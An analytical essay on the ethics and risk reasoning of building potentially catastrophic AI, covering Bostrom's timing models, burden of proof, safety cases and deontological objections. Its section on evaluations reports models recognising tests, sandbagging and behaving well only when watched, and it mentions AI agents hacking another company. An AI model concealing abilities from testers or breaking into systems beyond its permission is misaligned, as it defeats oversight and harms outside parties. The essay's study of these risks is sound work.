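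More recent critics raise scientific objections. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that with scientific claims, "you need to be able to prove or disprove them." Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI system could easily create a virus that kills everyone. He compares the task to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole, and points out that if it were easy, drug design would be very easy too. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own.

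These objections are not equally strong. The conflict of interest is real, but a company may either exaggerate the power of its product to impress investors or play down the danger to avoid regulation. The worry about attention concerns priorities, not the size of the risk. Declining to build a system also takes nothing away from the victims of biased software. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey seem able to worry about both kinds of harm. In it, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

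Khlaaf is right that nobody can refute a claimed 10% chance of extinction by waiting, since we would probably survive even if the claim were true. The same applies to a claim that the chance is one in a million. But people can test parts of the extinction scenario, such as whether AI systems break into computers without permission. In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem, the Los Angeles Times reports. That is far from extinction, but it means this part of the scenario is no longer speculation.

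Xing's objection is the most useful of these because it is about a specific obstacle, one that makes one route to extinction less likely without ruling it out. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much smarter system might trick a person into making the virus. Neither man can say how likely that is.

Despite his doubts, Newport wants companies to stop work on agents that have access to hacking tools and run for days without supervision or guardrails, because such a system can do enormous harm without being superintelligent. So a person can reject the predictions of extinction and still think that a company must not build a particular system.

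The sceptics are right to object when someone treats 10% as a measurement. But they don't show that the risk is small, because the lack of data undermines a low estimate just as much.

### The Trinity test

People have faced this kind of uncertainty before. In July 1942 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few colleagues at Berkeley to discuss the design of an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that the explosion would be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. Fusion releases energy, so the burning air might ignite the air around it, and the fire might spread around the planet. Hydrogen in the oceans raised a similar worry.

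Hans Bethe checked the numbers and soon concluded that fusion could not spread through the atmosphere, because the hot air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. Meanwhile, Oppenheimer had taken the train to Michigan to warn Arthur Compton, who was in charge of that part of the bomb project. In his 1956 memoir, Compton recalled thinking it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of humanity.

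The famous limit of three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth had been higher than that, and that it came out slightly lower. There are good reasons to doubt her account. Buck was writing 17 years after the event. Bethe insisted in 1976 that there had never been any such probability and that ignition was impossible. The physicists were also comparing the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose, and it is hard to see how they could have got a probability from that. Compton may have used "three in a million" to mean "practically zero".

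The first atomic bomb test, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The evening before, Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in their report of August 1946. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacts more readily than they believed. Even so, they found that the air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at extreme temperatures, but only a bomb far larger than any then planned could have heated enough air to those temperatures. They thought it unreasonable to expect the fire to spread, but wanted more work because of "the complexity of the argument" and the lack of satisfactory experiments.

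The Manhattan Project physicists were in one respect in a better position than Häggström allows. They had a calculation with a safety margin, based on physics they understood fairly well. AI developers are in a worse position because they have no comparable theory of when a trained system would turn against people.

But the physicists were not always right. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. Its designers assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing to the explosion, and the assumption seemed so safe that they didn't check it. The lithium-7 contributed a great deal, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the expected six or so. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

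### When the safety argument may be wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, shows how to allow for mistakes of this kind. Some people had feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, and physicists had replied with arguments that the chance was minute. The paper points out that such an argument gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument is sound.

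Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Either A is true or it is not, so there are two ways for X to happen, and their probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a developer's argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million. This figure is P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk would be 5%.

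P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

The total is about 0.05%, roughly 500 times the figure the developer would announce. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the total would hardly change if the developer refined its argument until it gave a risk of one in a billion. Even if the argument put the risk at zero, its chance of being wrong would have to be below one in 50,000 for the total to fall below one in a million, and below one in five million for the total to fall below Russell's limit of one in a hundred million. Few arguments about a new technology are nearly that reliable.

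A second argument can help if it doesn't depend on the first. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, both will be wrong only once in 10,000 cases, and the total risk falls to about six in a million. But two arguments that share an assumption can fail together. For example, if both assume that the model behaved normally during tests, both would fail if it behaved well only because it was being tested.

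The weak point of the formula is the 5%, which someone has to estimate and may have no good basis for. If the risk when the argument is wrong were only one in a thousand instead of 5%, the total in the first example would be about 11 in a million. The formula therefore cannot turn a guess into a trustworthy probability, but it does show that nobody should accept a tiny figure based on a single argument.

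Allowing for the chance that an argument is unsound also lowers risk estimates based on arguments for doom. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. A reader might give their argument a 40% chance of being sound, and put the risk at 99% if it is and 1% if it isn't. The total risk is then 0.99 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 0.6, or about 40%. That is less than half of 99%, but still 20 times Aaronson's limit of 2%. A reader who rejects their conclusion as unproven may therefore still have to oppose building such a system.

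### Rules for acting without a probability

When nobody has good grounds for giving a probability, a situation known as deep uncertainty, some philosophers look for a rule that works without one. Many of these rules are versions of the precautionary principle, which calls for protective action before anyone has proved a danger.

Jonas's rule, the simplest, is to give the bad forecast priority over the good one when experts disagree about the effects of a powerful technology. He reasoned that people may gamble with what is theirs but not with the whole of what belongs to others, and that no one has the right to gamble with humanity's existence. He also thought that people can live without the greatest goods but not with the greatest evils. This reasoning fits the case of a company that hopes to improve an already good world but might end it.

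Someone can forecast a bad outcome from anything, so a rule against every activity that could possibly cause a catastrophe can forbid both an activity and its remedy. The philosopher Neil Manson showed this in 2002 with the example of fossil fuels. Burning them could possibly lead to a climate catastrophe, so the rule would require us to stop. But stopping could possibly lead to economic collapse, then war, and finally a nuclear exchange, so the rule would forbid stopping too. Manson compared this with the traditional reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The reply is that there may be another god who punishes exactly that belief.

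The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), but he bases it on ordinary risks rather than remote possibilities. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and a regulator that delays a drug leaves patients untreated. He argues that the precautionary principle seems helpful only because people look at some risks and overlook others. He still defends a narrower version for catastrophic risks, under which regulators must consider what their precautions cost and what new risks they create.

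Stephen Gardiner had tried to meet such objections in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He starts from the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Someone who always followed it would never cross a road. Gardiner therefore takes over three conditions from Rawls and adds a fourth:

1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
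3. The other options have outcomes that they can hardly accept.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

The fourth condition, that the outcome be realistic, excludes Manson's chain of disasters and most frightening stories. Gardiner leaves open exactly what makes an outcome realistic. For AI, a sensible test would be that someone can describe how the system would cause the harm, people have observed some of the steps, and established science does not rule out the rest. Ordinary translation software fails this test, while an agent that can break into other companies' computers passes it for serious cyberattacks and arguably for worse harms.

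The first and third conditions hold for a frontier system that could realistically cause extinction, unless one trusts the expert panels' estimates enough to go back to calculating the risk from them. The second condition is the most disputed, because a delay would harm people with a fatal disease far more than healthy people.

Sunstein's objection also applies if not building the system could lead to extinction, for example because people fail to stop a pandemic that AI would have stopped. Both options would then have the same worst outcome, and maximin would give no reason to prefer either. But the fourth condition applies here too, so anyone who makes this argument needs a realistic account of how going without this particular system for the length of the delay would lead to extinction. That is harder to give than an account of how AI in general might someday save lives.

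### Who has to prove what

The second half of step 4 holds only if the burden of proof lies with the developer, as Häggström thinks it should. One reason to agree is that the developer chooses to create the risk and expects to profit from it. Another is that the developer has the model, the training records and the test results, most of which outsiders never see. The experts in the Delphi study gave developers of general-purpose AI, together with governments and standards bodies, the most responsibility for dealing with the risks, and considered users and the general public the most vulnerable.

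The possible mistakes are also unequal, because no one could correct the release of a system that kills everyone. A company that wrongly withholds a safe system can release it later, although people may have died in the meantime whom the system would have saved.

But the developer's burden of proof must have limits, because nobody can prove that a product is perfectly safe, and a critic could always invent another danger to disprove. Courts deal with a similar problem in two steps. One party may first have to produce enough evidence to make an issue worth deciding, and only then does it matter who must persuade the court. Likewise, an AI system's critics should first have to describe a realistic way it could do grave harm. The developer must then show that the risk is below the limit it set in advance. This spares the maker of translation software from having to answer every imagined danger,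 without requiring the public to prove that a frontier model will kill them.

In 1938, after a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people, the United States began requiring drug companies to show that new drugs are safe before selling them. Companies can do this because they can first try a drug on a few volunteers. An AI developer can release a model to a few customers, which may well reveal ordinary faults, but no small trial can show what would happen if the model escaped everyone's control.

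Engineers in other dangerous industries meet the burden with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI has itself called for safety cases. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that such documents can stop reflecting what anyone understands. Companies work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write their paperwork, so an executive may approve a coherent argument that nobody at the company understands.

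Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker should also have to show that they understand the case. Others would check whether this person can explain the argument, reason with it, predict what would follow from a change, challenge it and revise it. Barrett and colleagues were able to apply the method to an imaginary robotics company and to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, but they have not yet used the checks on actual decision-makers. The checks are valuable even when someone fails them, because an executive who cannot understand why a system is safe has learned that the company has not met its burden.

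### What tests can prove

Most of the evidence in a safety case for AI comes from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. The number of trials limits how small a risk these tests can rule out. If a model has a probability p of failing dangerously in any one trial, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so a model that passes 1,000 trials may still fail as often as three times in 1,000. To show with the usual 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

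Those trials would also have to resemble real use. Häggström argues that no finite number of tests can cover the situations and instructions a model will encounter after release. He adds that people tend to keep discovering new abilities in frontier models for many months.

His more serious objection concerns models that deceive their testers, for example by hiding an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can trust the results only if the model has neither the ability nor the inclination to deceive them, but they rely on the same tests to find out whether it has either, so he calls the procedure circular. He notes that in 2025 OpenAI listed sandbagging among the abilities it still hoped to develop tests for.

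The evidence that models recognise tests has grown since then. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, concluded in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had tried an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that same month. The model's output referred so often to being in a test that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

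A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, but some of the good behaviour of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently depended on recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signs of this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

Passing a safety test is weak evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model would probably recognise the test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, that a test catches 90% of dangerous models, and that harmless models always pass. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. Now suppose that a dangerous model has an 80% chance of recognising the test and behaving well. It then passes 82% of the time, so the chance that a model that passes is dangerous is 0.082/0.982, or about 8.4%, only slightly below the original 10%.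 A failure would still be strong evidence of danger, because harmless models always pass.

Evaluations are more convincing when they show that a model is unable to do something. If skilled testers with full access retrain a model to help them make a weapon, and it still cannot help, it is probably not hiding the ability. OpenAI could rely on this kind of argument for GPT-4, which did not seem able to replicate itself. Developers can no longer make this argument once a model has the dangerous ability, as the agents that hacked into another company in 2026 plainly did.

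The developer must then show either that the model would not use the ability or that safeguards would stop it. A model's recognition of tests undermines the first claim most. To check the second, testers can assume the model is hostile and attack the safeguards as it would. This check does not depend on the model's honesty, but it works only as long as the testers, with whatever tools they have, can find the attacks that the model could find, which they could not do for a superintelligent system.

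A developer can therefore meet the burden of proof if it can show that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, and perhaps also for a stronger system with safeguards that testers have seriously tried to break. If a system could get past both its testers and its safeguards, current evaluations cannot show that its risk is below one in a million, or even below Aaronson's 2%.

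## Weigh what is lost by not building

A developer that decides not to build a system gives up whatever good the system would have done. Step 5 of the argument includes the claim that this good does not justify going ahead. The good could be enormous. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from diseases and the effects of ageing, which a sufficiently capable AI system might learn to cure.

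### Surgery for a fatal illness

The most detailed case for accepting the danger comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had spent decades warning about human extinction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that developing superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient faces a small risk of death each day, and the risks add up. The operation might kill him at once, but it might also give him many healthy years. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

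His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Let L0 be the average number of years that people have left without it, L1 the number they would have after a successful launch, and x the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives people (1 − x)L1 years on average, so it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x)L1 > L0, which means x < 1 − L0/L1

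Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, because global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. For L1 he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the same as a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. The limit is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The limit falls to 33% if superintelligence would add only 20 years to the 40. It then depends heavily on age. To gain 20 years, someone with eight years left could accept a 71% risk, but someone with 60 years left could accept only 25%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict. He thinks that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, and that a society that prioritizes the worst-off should therefore launch sooner.

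A footnote in the paper shows how much the model leaves out. Bostrom writes that one can also read the probability of doom as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96% of people and give the other 4% 1,400 years each would pass the test, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Almost no one would think such a launch permissible. The model also gives no negative weight to losing control of the future. Bostrom notes that because some people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, the tolerable probability of misalignment could be as high as 100%.

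Bostrom is open about most of these limits. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people now alive, leaves future generations for later work and sets aside questions such as the moral status of digital minds. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In replies to readers of an online copy, he added that he would not endorse this point of view all things considered, though it might be one component of a better one.

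### How long to wait

A patient can also put off an operation until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom's later models allow for this. Safety work reduces the risk a little every year, but people die while they wait. Rearranging the formula in his appendix shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

Here m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch, m1 is the rate after it, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom uses 1/40 for m0 and 1/1,400 for m1. If each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, r is about 0.105 and p is about 19%. A developer would launch once the risk of killing everyone fell to p, which would take a little over nine years if the risk started at 50% and eight months if it started at 20%.

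Bostrom next allows for people caring less about distant years. If they discount the future by 3% a year, 40 more years are worth about 18 years, and 1,400 more years only about 33. When the choice is between launching now and never launching, that cuts the limit from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch would be twice as good, the limit rises to 72%. Finally, he allows for extra years being worth less to someone who already has many. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining years or kills them at once, although it leaves their expected number of years unchanged.

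The table shows the best waiting times with all three adjustments.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | launch now | launch now | launch now | never launch | never launch |
| 1% | launch now | 4 days | 4.4 years | 32 years | 46 years |
| 10% | launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years | 4.5 years |
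| 90% | 7 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes sense only when the risk is high and safety work reduces it slowly. If the work reduces the risk quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it doesn't reduce the risk at all, waiting has no benefit.

In another of Bostrom's models, safety work speeds up once developers have a system they could deploy, because they can study that system and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and diminishing returns after that. He therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should reach the capability quickly and then be ready to pause before full deployment, typically for some months or a few years. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret or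 military projects or turning into a permanent ban.

Two of the assumptions make launching early look better than it is. The first is a death rate of 1/40, which means that 2.5% of people, or 200 million, die each year. The actual figure, at 170,000 a day, is about 62 million, or 0.8%. A constant rate of 1/40 gives the right average lifespan, but it puts far too many deaths in the first few years, when most people die old. With the actual rate, the risk at which the formula favors launching falls from 19% to about 6%. The developer whose system started at 20% would then wait roughly ten years instead of eight months.

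The second assumption is that a system can cause a catastrophe only when someone launches it, so developers can safely study a finished system for as long as they like. But the AI agents that hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 were still inside OpenAI. Bostrom's model of safety testing is also optimistic, because in it a system's chance of failing a test equals its actual risk. A system that recognises tests and behaves well in them would fail less often than that. If the danger begins before release, there is much less reason to hurry towards the capability and then pause.

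### Later, smaller or safer benefits

The 97% figure applies only if the alternative is never to build superintelligence, and few people propose that. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it eventually. Suppose ten more years of work would make a system safe. About 620 million people would die in the meantime, or 8% of everyone now alive. Counting only lives, launching immediately would be better only if the risk of doing so was below about 8%. If the ten years would only halve the risk, that threshold would rise to about 14%. Both thresholds are far below 97%, but still much higher than Aaronson's 2%.

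The benefits are also uncertain. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter, concludes that nobody has good enough reason to expect a superintelligence that could solve humanity's major problems soon enough to justify substantial risks. Much of its evidence about the weaknesses of AI systems dates from 2024 or earlier, and the systems have improved a lot since. A better argument in the chapter is that problems such as climate change persist partly because solving them would require huge numbers of people to act against their short-term interests, and even a brilliant plan doesn't help if people refuse to follow it. This is less of an obstacle to curing diseases, since most patients want to get well, but new treatments still have to go through long clinical trials.

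Doubts of this kind change Bostrom's result much more if people discount the future. Suppose a successful launch had only a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years, and they otherwise kept their 40. The average after a success would be 176 years, so the limit would still be 77%, but with a 3% discount rate it would be about 7%. The very high limits depend on counting distant years at full value.

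Someone who doubts that AI could cure ageing should probably also doubt that it could kill everyone, because both take extraordinary abilities. But the two doubts need not be equally strong, because a cure for ageing, unlike a weapon, has to work safely in billions of people.

Narrower systems might provide many of the same benefits with less danger. AI systems that predict the structure of proteins already help biologists without needing goals of their own or the ability to break into computers. The draft chapter, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, argues that a system able to solve problems that defeat humans would need the freedom to set its own goals, and that this freedom would make it dangerous. If that is right, there is a strong case for using narrow systems wherever they are good enough. Narrow systems still carry some risk, since one that designs medicines might also help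 someone design a poison.

A developer should therefore count only the benefits that the dangerous system would add to what safer ones could achieve. Suppose superintelligence would extend people's remaining lives from 40 years to 60, but narrow systems could extend them to 55. The limit is then 1 − 55/60, or about 8%, instead of 33%. If superintelligence would give people 1,400 years, this correction hardly affects the choice between building now and never building, but it can still affect when to build. Bostrom says that an effective treatment for ageing, perhaps discovered with specialised AI, could justify a much longer delay. If the rate of age-related decline were going to fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait for safety work would involve less than ten years' worth of deaths at today's rate.

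### The patient has not agreed

Häggström replied to Bostrom in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). His main complaint is that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He thinks a developer would need at least the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. When a reader of the online copy made a related point, Bostrom answered that the patient in the surgery example presumably makes the final decision, and that analysing the odds can help whoever has to choose.

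That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means that doing the calculation doesn't entitle anyone to launch. A surgeon who is right about the odds still must not operate on a patient who refuses. Doctors do operate without consent on unconscious patients who would otherwise die within hours, but humanity can be asked and is not about to die. Launching would also be like operating on eight billion patients at once, most of whom are not seriously ill.

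Without superintelligence, everyone now alive will eventually die, as Bostrom says, but their children and grandchildren will live on, which extinction would prevent. Häggström objects that Bostrom's model leaves out how much people care about this. He guesses that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this guess, but it fits Bostrom's own observation that most people would refuse to bet their lives on a coin flip.

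Bostrom discusses people's concern for their relatives. Grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier launch for their grandparents' sake, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. But he counts only relatives who are already alive, so his model leaves out a woman's wish that her grandchildren will one day have children. Häggström considers the reply that people are confused about what they really want. He calls this paternalism and would not accept it as a justification for a 95% chance of everyone's death.

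The 95% figure is a little unfair to Bostrom. In his basic timing model, launching at that risk is best only if further safety work would achieve nothing, and with the adjustments in the table it is never best. Häggström also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to disown the conclusion by saying that he was only working out one point of view. The subtitle of Bostrom's paper does say that it covers "existing people". But the first sentence, which may be as far as a busy policymaker reads, compares superintelligence to risky surgery without that restriction.

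### Harming and failing to help

Another reply comes from duty-based ethics, and it would apply even if all of Bostrom's numbers were right. Most deontologists think that duties not to harm people are stricter than duties to help them. In 1967 the British philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a certain gas, but making it would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom nobody could move. Five deaths are worse than one, and nobody would intend the sixth patient's death. Foot still thought that the hospital must not make the gas, because the staff would be killing someone rather than failing to help five people.

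A developer that doesn't build a dangerous system is like a hospital that doesn't make a gas that would save several patients because the fumes would kill another. The people the developer might have saved die of cancer or old age, which it did not cause. But if it releases the system and the system kills people, the developer is responsible for exposing them to that danger. The duty to help also leaves more choice than the duty not to kill, because a company can help sick people in many ways. Everyone has a right not to be killed, but no cancer patient has a right to demand that OpenAI build a superintelligence. On this view, a developer is not entitled to risk other people's lives for the cures it would otherwise give up.

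The sixth patient in Foot's example is certain to die, but a dangerous AI system might not kill anyone. For the duty not to harm to apply to such a system, it must cover risks of harm as well as certain harm. It must still permit small risks, for the same reasons that an absolute right against risk is unworkable.

The sixth patient also has nothing to gain from the gas, whereas a successful launch might cure the same people it endangered. If the gamble is good for each person, it is hard to say whom the developer has sacrificed. This is the best answer a defender of Bostrom can give to a deontologist, and ex ante contractualists should take it seriously because they judge an act by each person's prospects beforehand. But even a favourable gamble needs consent or some other justification. And if a safer launch would be possible later, launching now would risk the lives of young and healthy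 people mainly for the sake of people who cannot wait.

Defenders of an early launch can say that delay also leads to deaths. They are right, and 62 million deaths a year is a major loss. A deontologist will classify allowing these deaths as a failure to help. That is plausible for a company that leaves a system unbuilt, but less plausible for a government that forbids everyone to build it, because stopping a stranger from throwing a rope to a drowning man is worse than failing to help him.

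Still, you may stop a rescuer who can reach the drowning man only by driving through a crowd. Whether you may stop him depends on whether he was entitled to go ahead, and that is what is in dispute for a dangerous AI system. The objection therefore doesn't defeat the duty not to harm. But it does show that people suffer when a system is held back, so anyone who delays one for safety should keep the delay as short as safety allows and support less dangerous ways of finding the same cures.

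### When enough is at stake

Few deontologists would let a million people die to avoid killing one. Threshold deontologists believe the duty not to harm is binding until enough is at stake, and beyond that point the right act depends on the consequences. Nozick left open whether rights may be violated to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". This threshold is an amount of good, so it is separate from any limit on the probability of harm.

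Ending disease and ageing would be about the largest benefit anyone could offer, but whether threshold deontologists should therefore side with Bostrom depends on how they set the threshold. If it is a fixed number, such as a net gain of a million lives, superintelligence could easily exceed it. Only the consequences would then matter, and they might justify a launch at a very high risk. But a fixed threshold would also allow someone to kill three billion people to save 3.01 billion others, which is surely not what most threshold deontologists have in mind.

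A more plausible threshold is a ratio. Suppose a developer must expect to save at least k people for every person it expects to kill. If success would save everybody and failure would kill everybody, the probability of failure p must satisfy

(1 − p)/p ≥ k, which means p ≤ 1/(1 + k)

A ratio of ten to one allows a risk of about 9%, a hundred to one allows about 1%, and a thousand to one allows about 0.1%. These are the highest limits each ratio can give, because they assume the system would save everyone. The limits are lower if it would cure only some people, or if a safer system could cure many of the same people a few years later.

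Threshold deontologists usually have in mind someone who prevents a disaster by breaking a duty. Human extinction would be the greatest disaster, so their view gives a company good reason to break a contract with its investors if that is the only way to avoid a launch that might kill everyone. Their view would most clearly support a risky launch if something else were about to wipe out humanity and only the AI system could prevent it. Ordinary mortality is terrible, but humanity survives it, so it isn't that kind of emergency.

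### How much future people count

Consequentialists don't need to distinguish harming from failing to help, but they disagree about whose lives to count. A one-year delay results in the loss of about 62 million lives. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Suppose 800 billion more people will live if humanity survives. A consequentialist who gives each of them 1% of the weight of a living person should accept the delay for a reduction of 0.4 points, and one who gives them full weight should accept it for a reduction of less than 0.01 points.

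Bostrom took the second approach in a 2003 paper, which showed that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they make extinction less likely. His 2026 paper also describes a model by Binder, in which the only downside of waiting is that something else might destroy civilisation first. If that risk is 0.1% a year, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by more than about 0.1%. Someone who thinks war or a pandemic has a 1% chance of destroying civilisation each year should launch much sooner, even if they care about future generations.

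It also matters whether the future people have to be human. According to AI Frontiers, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished the risk to all intelligent life originating on Earth from the risk to humans. Even utilitarians who would accept AI systems as humanity's successors have no good reason to hurry. Nobody knows whether such systems would be conscious, let alone happy, and taking a decade to find out would sacrifice almost none of the value of a future lasting millions of years.

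## Test the reply that someone else will build it

Step 5 also includes the claim that the conduct of rivals doesn't justify going ahead. Suppose a second taxi is waiting at the bridge, and its driver will take the same family over the gap if the first driver refuses. The first driver may say that refusing would achieve nothing or, if he drives better than the second, that the family is safer with him. AI developers make both claims about themselves. Each needs its own evidence, and so does a third claim they often add, that only a company with one of the most capable systems can influence how the others behave.

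### What the companies say

In 2019 Sam Altman said that "technology happens because it is possible", a remark that Häggström compares to one by Oppenheimer. Taken literally, Altman's remark means that no single company's refusal changes anything. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, later made public in a lawsuit, Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The point about Google is a different claim, that refusing would make things worse by leaving the lead to someone less suitable.

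Anthropic makes this second claim openly. In its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, it calls its work a calculated bet and says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to others who care less about safety. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September 2026, similarly wrote of his former colleagues that "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

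OpenAI made the claim about influence in its 2018 charter, which says that the company must be at the cutting edge because advocacy for policy and safety would not be enough. Anthropic gave a related reason in *Core Views on AI Safety* in 2023, arguing that safety researchers need access to the largest models because some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability.

A company can't consistently combine the first claim with the other two. If its withdrawal would change nothing, its presence can't be making AI safer.

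There is some evidence that a leading company can influence its rivals. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied its safeguards to its models' abilities, and OpenAI and Google published similar ones within about eight months. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit. A leading company can also set a bad example, and Anthropic arguably did so in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The need for influence and access supports staying close to the frontier, but not necessarily pushing it forward.

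### George and the keener chemist

Bernard Williams described the same dilemma in 1973. In the extract published as *Against Utilitarianism*, George is a chemist who can't find work. His wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the laboratory will still be there and the job will go to a chemist without his scruples, who would probably pursue the research "with greater zeal".

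If only consequences matter, George should apparently accept the job, since his family would be better off and work on the weapons would go more slowly. Williams objected that this reasoning makes people answer for too much, because it treats George as equally responsible for what the other chemist would do and for what he does himself. Williams called this idea "negative responsibility". According to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of lecture notes, he put more emphasis on a second objection, that nobody can think like a utilitarian and keep his integrity. George has built part of his life around opposing such weapons, and he would have to abandon that commitment whenever somebody else's plans changed the calculation.

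This is a good defence of George if he refuses, but it is less useful against an AI company. Anthropic's founders set up the company to build advanced AI, so building it doesn't violate their integrity. If they have a duty to stop, they owe it to the people whose lives they put at risk.

### Glover on making no difference

Jonathan Glover (2003) takes the excuse more seriously in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of an essay first published in English in 1975. He defends the consequentialist view that an act is not wrong if it really makes no difference to the outcome, but he thinks people claim far too often that their acts make no difference. Somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer or to supervise a gas chamber, and few people would accept that as a reason to take the job.

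One common mistake is to treat a tiny share of a harm as no harm at all. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, because their consciences trouble them, each bandit takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say he has not noticeably harmed anyone, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that when a harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for his fraction of it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) gives pollution as a real example.

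When many groups speed up AI research, the harm from each is often small but the total is large. If 100 groups each bring superintelligence three days closer, each can truthfully say that three days hardly matter, but together they leave the people trying to make it safe with 300 fewer days.

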